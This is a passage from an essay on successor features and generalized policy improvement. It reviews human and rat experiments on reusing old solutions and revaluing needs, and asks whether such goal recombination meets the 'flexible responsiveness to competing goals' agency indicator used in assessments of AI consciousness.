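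In a follow-up, *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) looked for the same strategy in the brain. In a scanner, 38 people played a game in which they collected gems from one of four cities. Each city held different amounts of three types of gem. A screen showed the current price of each type, which could be negative. The profit was the sum, over the three types, of the number of gems times their price. The gem counts are therefore the features φ, and the prices are the weights w.

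During training, one type of gem always had a price of zero, and the same two cities were always best. In the test, all three types had non-zero prices, and one of the other two cities was always best. No non-negative combination of the training prices gives the third type a non-zero price, so every test task required extrapolation within the span. The table shows the profit from each city, calculated from the published prices and numbers of gems.

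| Test prices | Old favourite 1 | Old favourite 2 | Other city 1 | Other city 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, −1) | 80 | −100 | −90 | 90 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 40 | 160 | 180 | 50 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 180 | −120 | 200 | 30 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 60 | 240 | −20 | 250 |

People chose one of the two old favourites on 69% of test trials, compared with 50% by chance. When they did, they picked the better of the two 93% of the time, although they got no feedback on these trials. They earned an average of 147 points per choice. Random choices would have earned 77, always picking the better old favourite 165, and always picking the best city 180. Reusing the better old solution therefore earned only 15 points less per choice than finding the best city, and people might have considered the other cities more carefully if this difference had been larger.

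But the results don't quite match the GPI formula. In a one-step choice, someone with complete records who used GPI would pick the best city, just as the forager at C finds the oasis. Hall-McMaster and colleagues tested a more limited version, in which people keep records only of the cities that were best in training. This limit may be realistic, since people visited each of the other cities only about three times per block during training. People who remembered the contents of these other cities less accurately reused old solutions more often.

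But a planner who had forgotten what was in the other cities would make the same choices. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can rule out planning with a complete model but not with a partial one. Two other explanations account for much of the behaviour. On the last task in the table, people were evenly split between the better old favourite and the best city, as a universal value function would predict. On the other three tasks, they could have identified the most valuable type of gem and recalled a training task in which it was also the most valuable.

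The brain data give some support to the idea that people compared old solutions. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize each city from brain activity, then applied it to the test trials. From activity in visual areas at the back of the brain, the classifier gave the better old favourite an average probability of 28%, compared with 25% by chance. It gave a lower probability to the city that was actually best. People with a stronger signal for the better old favourite also chose it more often. Brain activity also showed traces of the other old favourite, which someone who looked only at the most valuable gem would have no reason to consider.

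A similar signal in the prefrontal cortex disappeared when the researchers left out trials on which people chose the city in question. They also did not detect the gem numbers, which people would need to work out a city's value under new prices. The numbers may have been present in a form that the classifier couldn't detect. The evidence so far suggests that people bring old solutions to mind on new tasks, but not that they use successor features to value them.

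### Solving problems before they arise

People might also prepare for goals they have never pursued. In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) call their version of this idea *multitask preplay*. For example, someone looking for coffee in a new neighbourhood may pass a grocery shop. Later, they mentally replay the walk, imagine turning off towards the shop, and learn from the imagined trip as if it had been real. When they eventually need groceries, they already know the way and need little further planning.

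Suppose the forager walks from J to C and then to the berry patch. While it rests, it recalls C, imagines going to the oasis instead, and uses the imagined trip to update its predictions for C and J. The agents in the paper learned a separate set of action values for each goal in this way, but the forager could learn successor features instead. Its prediction for going Ahead from J would then move towards (6.3, 6.3), and with GPI it would go to the oasis. Preplay could therefore overcome GPI's one-action limit, but only if the forager has a model that predicts where the imagined moves lead.

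A series of maze experiments, each with 100 people, tested preplay. People first learned to reach some objects and then had to reach a new one nearby. In one experiment, a shortcut opened before the test. The shortest route then took 55 steps, and a route that began along a familiar path took 61. People still reused part of a familiar path 63% of the time. People did much the same in an earlier experiment without the shortcut, where they made their first move about 19% faster when they reused a path than when they took a new one. If they had planned each route from scratch, they should not have started the longer route faster.

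Two further experiments measured how long people took to begin. In one, they started either partway along a familiar path, 56 steps from the new object, or in an unfamiliar part of the maze, 44 steps away. They responded slightly faster from the familiar place, although it was farther from the object. In the other, they started where the new route left the familiar path, so none of the remaining route overlapped with their training. They still responded 10–16% faster than from an unfamiliar place at the same distance, even when they hadn't known during training which object they would have to find.

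These response times fit preplay, but someone suddenly placed somewhere unfamiliar may also need a moment to work out where they are. Carvalho and colleagues describe their evidence as indirect and note that people might stay on familiar paths because unknown ones seem risky, though they think preplay is the simplest explanation for all the results together.

The comparison with artificial agents does not show that people store something other than successor features. In the shortcut experiment, an agent with successor features reached the new object only 8% of the time, while the preplay agent succeeded 98% of the time. But the agent with successor features had never been to the new object, so its records contained no route there. The preplay agent had a perfect model of the maze and could use it to work out the route, so the result shows the value of having a model.

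The preplay agent also reused familiar paths 99.5% of the time, compared with 63% for people. Depth-first search, a planning method, was closer to people at 39%, but it doesn't explain why they responded faster on familiar paths. The preplay agent doesn't explain why people took the shortcut so often. Some people may have planned while others relied on what they had worked out earlier, or the same person may have done both.

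Preplay did work in a more complex setting, a two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft in which people could see only a small part of the world during the test. Participants reused familiar paths 67% of the time, whether or not they had known the future goal. In a separate test without human participants, preplay agents also did better than the alternatives in 10,000 new worlds. Their advantage depended partly on certain things usually being close together, and their performance fell when the researchers removed this regularity.

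### A need the animal has never had

In all these experiments, the researchers told people how much each goal was worth. Animals have to get this information from their own bodies, sometimes when they need something for the first time. Salt is a good test because, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) explains, laboratory rats almost never run short of it. An experimenter can therefore create a need that a rat has never had.

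Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that each slid out of a wall. After one lever appeared, the rats received a salt solution directly into their mouths. It was about three times as salty as seawater, and they found it disgusting. After a second lever appeared, they received sugar water, and after the third, nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

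The researchers then gave the rats injections that made their bodies respond as if they were short of salt. The next day the levers appeared again, without any salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it, even though salt that strong had always tasted unpleasant to them. They approached the sugar lever as much as before and ignored the third lever. Several days later, when their salt levels had returned to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

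We can model a rat's shift from avoiding salt to seeking it as a change in one weight. Suppose the rat's features are φ = (sweetness, saltiness), and one unit of each counts equally. The salt weight is normally −1 and becomes +1 when the rat is short of salt.

| Lever | ψ = (sweetness, saltiness) | Value if w = (1, −1) | Value if w = (1, 1) | Behaviour when short of salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | approached, as before |
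| Salt | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | approached for the first time |
| Control | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | ignored, as before |

The rat's predictions about the levers stay the same, and only the weight on salt changes sign. This is extrapolation within the span of earlier weights, because the rat had only experienced a negative weight on salt. The model works only if the rat recorded that the lever led to saltiness. If it had recorded only that something unpleasant followed, a new need for salt would not have made the lever attractive.

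Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, in which the body's state adds to the value the rat has learned:

value = r + log κ + γ × (value of what follows)

Here r is the learned value, and κ is normally 1, so log κ is 0. When the rat needs salt, κ rises, and a large enough rise makes a negative value positive. But if κ were the same for every lever, the sugar and control levers should also have become more attractive. Neither did, so the effect must be specific to cues for salt. The researchers also conclude that the rats used a memory of the salty taste, separate from their memory of how unpleasant it was. In both models, therefore, the rat stores what the lever predicts separately from how much it currently wants that outcome.

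In *homeostatic* models, such as the one in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), the value of salt depends on how far the body's salt level is from a healthy one. Under this rule, 2 units of salt harm a rat that is already at the healthy level, because they take it 2 units too high, but help a rat that is 6 units short, because they leave it only 4 units short. A single weight with a changing sign simplifies this by leaving out the point at which the rat has had enough.

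It is harder to explain how the rat knew the new weight for saltiness. Artificial agents receive their weights from a designer or estimate them from rewards. The rat had no designer, and it could not estimate the weight from rewards because it had not yet tasted salt in its new state. Its body must have supplied the weight. When an animal runs short of salt, its body makes more aldosterone and angiotensin II, two hormones that act on the brain. Wild animals often run short of salt, so evolution could have given rats both a feature for saltiness and a rule for setting its weight. Because the rats' ancestors had faced this need, even though these rats had not, the experiment gives us no reason to expect the same success with a need that their ancestors never had.

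Even with salt, an animal can apparently revalue a cue at once without revaluing every action that leads to the same outcome. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats that were short of salt did not take actions that had previously produced it until they had tasted it again in that state. Hurley gives a similar example of rats that avoided the place where sugar arrived but kept pressing the lever for it.

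We can't tell from the experiment whether the rats used successor features or a model. Salt directly followed the lever, so a one-step model and a long-run prediction would contain the same information. The rats also never had to choose between salt and sugar, so the experiment shows that the value of one thing could change sign, but not whether the rats could weigh it correctly against something else.

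### Using both stored predictions and models

The evidence best supports the view that people both reuse stored solutions and plan with a model. They reuse stored solutions even when better ones are available, which a planner with a complete model wouldn't do. They also adapt to changed routes without travelling them from the beginning, which would be impossible with stored successor features alone. Preplay is one way to combine the two, since a person could use a model while resting and rely on the stored results when acting.

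People can also separate things that successor features combine. *Generalizing to generalize* (2020) reports three experiments in which people had to learn where the reward was in a maze and which actions would move them around it. They carried both kinds of knowledge over to a new maze, jointly or separately depending on how closely the two had gone together before. In *Decomposing dynamical subprocesses for compositional generalization* (2024), people learned the structure of sequences separately from the items in them and applied it to new situations. A model based on successor features could not reproduce this transfer.

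The evidence for rats is weaker. The salt experiment is consistent with rats recombining a fixed set of features, with the relevant one supplied by evolution, but it is equally consistent with a simple model.

None of these experiments tested whether people or animals can respond to a new goal that depends on something they have never recorded. In the gem game, for example, people saw how many gems of each type there were and knew how to calculate the profit. The results therefore support recombination within a set of features, but they don't show whether that set is fixed.

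Hall-McMaster and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether someone is using stored predictions or planning with a partial model. In a task with several steps, a planner should be able to report what each step along a familiar route contains. Someone who has stored only successor features would know the route's total but not which step each part of it came from.

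## Does recombination meet the demand for flexible trade-offs?

A rat that suddenly needs salt and a forager that suddenly needs water can both change what they seek without relearning where things are. AE-1, the agency indicator, mentions "flexible responsiveness to competing goals". Searches found no published assessment of successor features or GPI against this indicator, though it seems natural to say that an agent with both has this responsiveness. Butlin and colleagues mention several computational ways to balance an animal's drives, including the modules whose scores an agent adds up, but not successor features. They also examine three AI systems for agency, crediting a simulated rodent that learned by reinforcement, for example, and questioning a robot controller that learned to imitate people. These case studies are about learning from feedback and having a body, not trade-offs.

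Two other works come close. Das (2023), in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, starts from the same indicators but uses a different theory of consciousness to ask what an AI system's agency would feel like. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (2026) tests small artificial agents for behaviour that resembles signs of consciousness, and uses their success at navigation only to check competence. The two arguments below and the verdicts on them are therefore new, though built from published claims, and the people cited might not endorse them.

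### The case that it does

1. AE-1 asks for priorities that follow shifting circumstances.
2. Changing the weights w reorders an agent's priorities at once, without retraining.
3. The value ψ · w compares all the agent's goals on one scale.
4. So an agent with successor features and GPI responds flexibly to competing goals.

Butlin and colleagues' example of an animal balancing its drives supports the opening premise, as does the midbrain theory of consciousness, which they cite in favour of the indicator. On that theory, consciousness depends on a model of the animal in its surroundings that is "weighted by the current needs and state of the agent". A list of weights for current needs fits this description well. But a hawk appearing over the clearing also changes the forager's circumstances, without making it hungrier or thirstier, so the premise helps the argument only if "circumstances"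 means the agent's needs.

The claim about reordering priorities holds exactly for how the agent values its old behaviours, but less well for how it acts. As water becomes more important than food, the forager at the junction J switches from turning left to turning right, so it does respond to the ratio between its needs. But with only its food and water policies, it never takes the compromise route to the oasis. The argument still holds because AE-1 requires responsiveness, not optimal choice. If AE-1 required the best choice, most of the people in the gem-trading experiment would have failed it too.

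The other doubts are about who sets the weights and whether a weighted sum is the kind of common scale Butlin and colleagues meant.

### Where the weights come from

In most experiments with artificial agents, researchers gave the agent either the weights or some sample rewards from which it could estimate them. A critic could say that the researchers set the priorities and the agent merely carried them out. Similarly, a driver who tells a satnav to avoid toll roads has already weighed time against money.

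Butlin and colleagues assume that whether a system is conscious depends only on its computations, so their indicators can't depend on anything outside it, including where a signal originates. They imagine a system that works to keep an "energy measure" from dropping, although an operator would supply its energy whatever it did. It performs the same computations as a system that could actually run out of energy. Similarly, if two foragers receive identical weights, one from sensors in its stomach and the other from a keyboard, everything they compute from then on is the same. On this assumption, neither is a better candidate for consciousness than the other.

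This answers only part of the criticism, because an animal also has to turn its bodily condition into priorities. If a researcher does that and gives the agent a finished list of weights, the agent never performs the calculation, and someone who thinks computations are what matter can fairly say that one is missing. That objection would not apply to an agent that received a measurement of its needs and had to convert it into priorities itself.

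Engineers can build in the conversion from needs to weights. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) builds on a model by Keramati and Gutkin in which reward depends on the agent's internal state, and maximizing reward is equivalent to keeping that state close to its healthy level. Suppose the forager is 8 units short of food and 4 units short of water, and measures its overall need as half the sum of the squared shortfalls, (8² + 4²)/2 = 40. A small bite of food reduces this need by about 8 per unit, and a sip of water by about 4 per unit. The forager can therefore work out weights of (8, 4) from its own condition.

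These weights are accurate only for small meals. The 10 units at the berry patch would leave the forager 2 units too full, so its need would fall to (2² + 4²)/2 = 10, an improvement of 30. The oasis would leave it with 1 unit too little food and 3 units too much water, so its need would fall to 5. That is an improvement of 35, or 31.5 after discounting, which makes the oasis the better choice from J. But with weights of (8, 4), the forager values the berry patch at 80 and the oasis route at 75.6, so it would turn left even if it had stored the oasis policy.

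Adding the sum of the squared amounts of food and water to φ, with a weight of −½, corrects this. On arrival, the berry patch is then worth 80 − 50 = 30 and the oasis 84 − 49 = 35, which are the true improvements. This would fail again on a trip with several meals, because the shortfalls would change between meals. So an agent can generate its own weights, but realistic needs quickly require features that a designer might not think to include.

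A designer also chose the rule that turns shortfalls into weights. In a sense, the rats that wanted salt were also given their rule, presumably by evolution. If being given a rule disqualifies the forager, the rats are disqualified too.

The forager did learn for itself what its actions lead to. This matters because Butlin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who counts an output as an action only if the system's own sensitivity to the output's benefits explains why the system produces it. A thermostat fails this test because its designer's knowledge explains what it does. At the clearing C, the forager walks on to the oasis because it has learned how much food and water are there, so it passes.

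### Is a weighted sum a common currency?

*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026), a paper on teams of agents with successor features, calls the formula Q = ψ · w a "pricing identity". The name fits because ψ lists quantities, w lists the value of each unit, and the total lets the agent compare a meal with a drink. In this sense the agent has a common currency. It also has a small version of the centralised architecture that Butlin and colleagues mention, because one calculation combines information about all its goals before it acts.

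However, a supermarket till does the same sum, and nobody thinks this makes it more likely to be conscious. This is the problem of minimal implementation, in which a very simple system may satisfy the wording of an indicator without being a serious candidate for consciousness. Shiller and colleagues point out that every view of consciousness can be satisfied in "fairly trivial ways".

The till fails AE-1 because it neither learns nor pursues a goal. The forager does both, but its world has only two places, three actions and two features, and its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

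One response is to accept that such a simple agent satisfies the indicator but treat this as weak evidence. In Shiller and colleagues' model, a feature is *demanding* if unconscious systems rarely have it. If a feature strongly supports consciousness but is strongly undemanding, finding it multiplies the odds of consciousness by only about 1.1, while finding it absent multiplies them by 0.14. The ability to compute a weighted sum is surely undemanding, since many unconscious devices have it. Being able to compare its needs therefore hardly makes an agent a better candidate for consciousness, though being unable to compare them at all might make it a much worse one.

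Another response is to require more than a common scale of value. Moffat's *Perspectival Control Identity Theory* identifies consciousness with an internal state that makes an agent's competing needs comparable. The state must also last over time, other processes must depend on it for control and learning, and their outputs must affect it. The value ψ · w does little more than make needs comparable. The agent has no further use for these values once it has chosen an action, and the weights don't affect what it perceives or how it learns the successor features of a given policy.

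The four-room experiments were a small exception. The agent kept updating the successor features of whichever policy had the highest value, so the comparison influenced what it learned next, though this is still far from what Moffat describes.

Researchers could test whether the common scale has a richer role by removing it and checking what else changes. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* runs a similar test on a component for affect, a simple stand-in for feeling good or bad. The agents needed this component to keep a stable preference between corridors, to scan their surroundings in a structured way and to stay cautious for a while after a threat. Removing w from the forager would stop it from choosing between food and water but change nothing else about it.

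So the premise about a single scale is true, but it gives little support to the idea that the agent feels anything. Even if animals use conscious pleasure and displeasure as their currency, it doesn't follow that every system with a currency feels pleasure.

### The case that it does not

1. A trade-off extends to new circumstances only if the agent can weigh what it has not weighed before.
2. Successor features and GPI weigh only combinations of fixed features.
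3. So the method merely interpolates, and its trade-offs do not extend to new circumstances.

The conclusion is wrong, because the forager extrapolates successfully when water becomes harmful but fails to interpolate when food and water count equally, since it doesn't reach the oasis. The method fails when the features omit something that matters, when the dynamics change, or when the best behaviour takes several unfamiliar actions in a row. A fairer conclusion is that the method recombines goals only within the span of its features.

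The opening premise can also mean two things. If "what it has not weighed before" means familiar things in a new proportion, the method often meets the demand. If it means something the agent has never recorded, the premise requires more than Butlin and colleagues' example does, since an animal balancing hunger, thirst and cold has much the same drives all its life.

A defender of the method can add that every finite agent has a fixed set of features at any given time. A rat with no way to detect salt could not have learned which lever came before it, however much it needed salt later. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this comparison. It argues that how a living agent represents its surroundings depends on its current goals. Someone trying to cross a busy road needs to represent where the crossing is, which may not matter at other times. If the paper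 is right, animals have nothing quite like φ, a list of features that stays the same while the goals vary.

The defender could reply that φ might be very long, with most of its features weighted at zero until they are needed. But the agent would then have to track every feature under every stored policy, in case it mattered later.

A better reason to resist the comparison is that a finite agent needn't combine its features by adding them up. If an outcome may or may not include food, and may or may not include water, there are four possible outcomes and 24 ways to rank them without ties. An agent that adds a weight for food to a weight for water can produce only 8 of these rankings. For example, it can't rank "both" first and "neither" second, although that ranking would suit a forager that becomes ill if it has one without the other.

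With an extra feature for having both items, the agent can produce all 24 rankings. But with ten items, it would need 1,023 features to produce every ranking of the possible combinations. The strongest objection to the method is therefore that it can combine features only by adding their weighted values. Every finite agent has a limited set of features, but not every agent has to combine them only by addition.

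The defender can also point out that agents can gain features by converting old rewards or learning from recorded movements, and gain behaviours by storing more policies. Brantley and colleagues' method covers every possible policy, though they also developed an approximate version because the exact computation can become intractable. But more behaviours don't help with a goal that the features leave out.

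The critic replies, correctly, that all these additions take learning, so the agent is no longer zero-shot. To allow for the hawk, the forager would need a new feature for hawks, and it would have to learn how many hawks each action leads to under each stored policy. It would need at least one trip to the clearing to correct its prediction for going Ahead from J, though one might be enough.

But AE-1 doesn't require zero-shot behaviour. Its definition begins with learning from feedback, and under the theory that inspired its rider, the test is whether an animal can learn about something new. A forager that learned to avoid the hawk after one encounter would be flexible by any ordinary standard. The rejoinder is still right that this flexibility would come from the agent's learning, not from successor features or GPI. It would also matter whether the forager formed the new feature itself,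 because a designer who has to notice the hawk and add a feature for it has done the hardest part of adapting.

### Three foragers compared

To see how much the fixed features matter, we can compare the successor-feature agent with two others.

The first of these is a forager with a lookup table that stores the best action at J and at C for each of 101 mixtures of hunger and thirst, in steps of one percentage point. With weights of 0.5 each, it walks from J to the oasis and gets 6.3, whereas the forager using GPI with its food and water policies gets 5. Someone who tested both foragers only on the mixtures in the table would conclude that the one with the table was more flexible.

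If the spring shrinks from 10 units of water to 5, the oasis is always a better place to get water. This makes 37 of the table's entries for J and 30 of its entries for C wrong, and the forager has to relearn each of them. The successor-feature agent only has to correct five numbers. Four are for the water it gets by going right from each place, under each of its two policies. The fifth is for going Ahead from J and then following the water policy. After that, its values for both old behaviours are correct again for every weighting, including unlisted ones.

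The forager with the table also never compares food with water when it acts, so the reasons for including competing goals in AE-1 don't apply to it, even though its behaviour fits the wording. If a designer filled in the table, the forager doesn't meet the requirement to learn from feedback either.

A neural network that takes the weights as input might make a comparison, produce a stored answer, or do some of both, and it can be hard to tell which. Butlin and colleagues warn that researchers may not be able to tell whether a system has an indicator from its architecture, training and behaviour, and may have to examine what it has learned internally. An agent that keeps ψ and w separate is easier to assess, because its designers can see where the comparison takes place.

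The other forager is a planner. It has learned a map, and its reward is a weighted sum of the same two features. If the spring shrinks, it changes two entries and plans again. It finds the oasis from J without having practised the route, and once it knows a path has closed, it can work out a detour. But like the successor-feature agent, it can only express goals as weighted sums of those two features, and neither feature represents hawks, so it can't avoid the hawk.

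Butlin and colleagues note that computational neuroscientists interpret goal-directed action in animals as planning with a learned model. They also say that a system with a general capacity for forming beliefs and selecting actions would automatically satisfy AE-1. So a planner that balances food against water is a strong candidate for AE-1. If fixed features disqualified the successor-feature agent, they would also disqualify this planner, which seems too strict. The successor-feature agent is worse than the planner at finding new routes, but it has the same range of goals.

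### A verdict for each kind of novelty

The table shows how the three foragers cope with each kind of new situation.

| What is new | Lookup table | Successor features with GPI | Planner with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture of needs it trained on | only if listed | values old behaviours correctly, may miss the best route | yes |
| Weights outside the trained range | only if listed | values old behaviours correctly, may miss the best route | yes |
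| A reward that is not a weighted sum | no | only if a weighted sum comes close | only if a weighted sum comes close |
| Something the features leave out | no | no | no |
| Changed dynamics | no | only after relearning the affected predictions | yes, once its map is up to date |

When its needs change, whether inside or outside the trained range, the successor-feature agent meets the demand for flexible trade-offs with some limits. It compares its goals again under each new weighting and acts on the comparison as far as its stored policies allow. AE-1's example is about shifting needs, so this is enough to satisfy the indicator as Butlin and colleagues explain it, provided that the agent itself turns its needs into weights.

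When the reward is not a weighted sum of the features, whether recombination works depends on the case. The forager that is 8 units short of food can't express its need exactly with only the food and water features, but it can with one more feature. A forager that can use food and water only together may do well or badly, depending on how rich the oasis is and which policies it has stored.

Recombination does not meet the demand for flexible trade-offs in the case of the hawk. Changing the weights cannot help until the forager has a new feature, and a large change in the world may not affect its existing features at all.

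Recombination also fails to meet the demand after a landslide closes a path, until the agent has relearned every prediction that depended on that path. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* addresses a social version of this problem. An agent's teammates are part of its environment, so a change in their goals can make its old predictions wrong even if its own goals stay the same. The paper describes a method that gives ψ an extra input about the teammates, so that the predictions remain valid when the teammates' goals change. Like the dynamics features that other researchers have used, this helps with changes the designer has anticipated.

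The successor-feature agent meets only half of Hurley's standard. It can use familiar means to reach a new goal, as when it revalues an old route under new weights. But when a path closes, it generally can't find a new way to reach a familiar goal, although the planner can.

The agent does better than a thermostat on Hurley's further condition, that an agent must be able to make mistakes. If the forager turns left when its weights for food and water are equal, we can tell that it is failing to get the most from both, not successfully pursuing food alone. If it expects water and finds none, its prediction was wrong whatever its weights are. It is harder to say whether the weights themselves could be wrong. If someone types them in, nothing inside the agent could make them incorrect, but a forager that derives them from its shortfalls could misjudge how hungry it is. A simulated forager may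 also lack the kind of history that Hurley thinks helps to make mistakes possible independently of a designer's intentions.

Evans's generality constraint applies here only by analogy. If the constraint requires that any feature can take any weight, the agent fully meets it when evaluating old behaviours, whatever it trained on. The agent meets it less well when acting, because it may have no policy suited to the new weights. If the constraint also covers ideas such as "food, but only with water", the agent fails to meet it, because it cannot form that combination from its separate features.

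### How much a positive verdict would matter

Even if recombination clearly met the demand for flexible trade-offs, this would barely change the probability that the forager is conscious. Butlin and colleagues say that their indicators differ in how much they raise this probability, and that some combinations are much stronger evidence than others. They suspect that a few indicators add little on their own. AE-1 is not among their examples, but a minimal version of it might well add little too.

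Shiller and colleagues' model starts every system at a 1/6 probability of being conscious, or odds of 1 to 5, which they chose mainly to make the results easy to compare. For a rough calculation, suppose that 60% of conscious systems and 25% of unconscious ones can trade off one motivation against another, which corresponds to middling settings in the model. Finding this ability in a system would then multiply the odds by 2.4 and raise the probability from 17% to 32%.

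In the model, however, an indicator is often evidence for a narrow ability, which is evidence for a broader feature, which is evidence for consciousness. If all three links are as strong as the one in this example, the probability rises only from 17% to 18%. The settings are only illustrative, but the results for whole systems also suggest that no single indicator can have much effect. All the indicators together multiplied the odds by about 28 for humans and by less than 5 for chickens.

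In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) doubts that we can learn anything about advanced AI from such calculations. McClelland imagines a system with every indicator on Butlin and colleagues' list, including AE-1, and argues that we still couldn't judge whether it was conscious. The evidence behind the indicators comes from living organisms, so we can't use it to determine whether an artificial system has the indicators because it is conscious or because it mirrors processes that go with consciousness in animals.

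McClelland reserves this agnosticism for sophisticated future systems and considers doubts that the AI systems of 2024 are conscious well founded. A forager with two features, three actions and a list of weights is far simpler than those 2024 systems, so even on this view we can doubt that it is conscious rather than remain agnostic.
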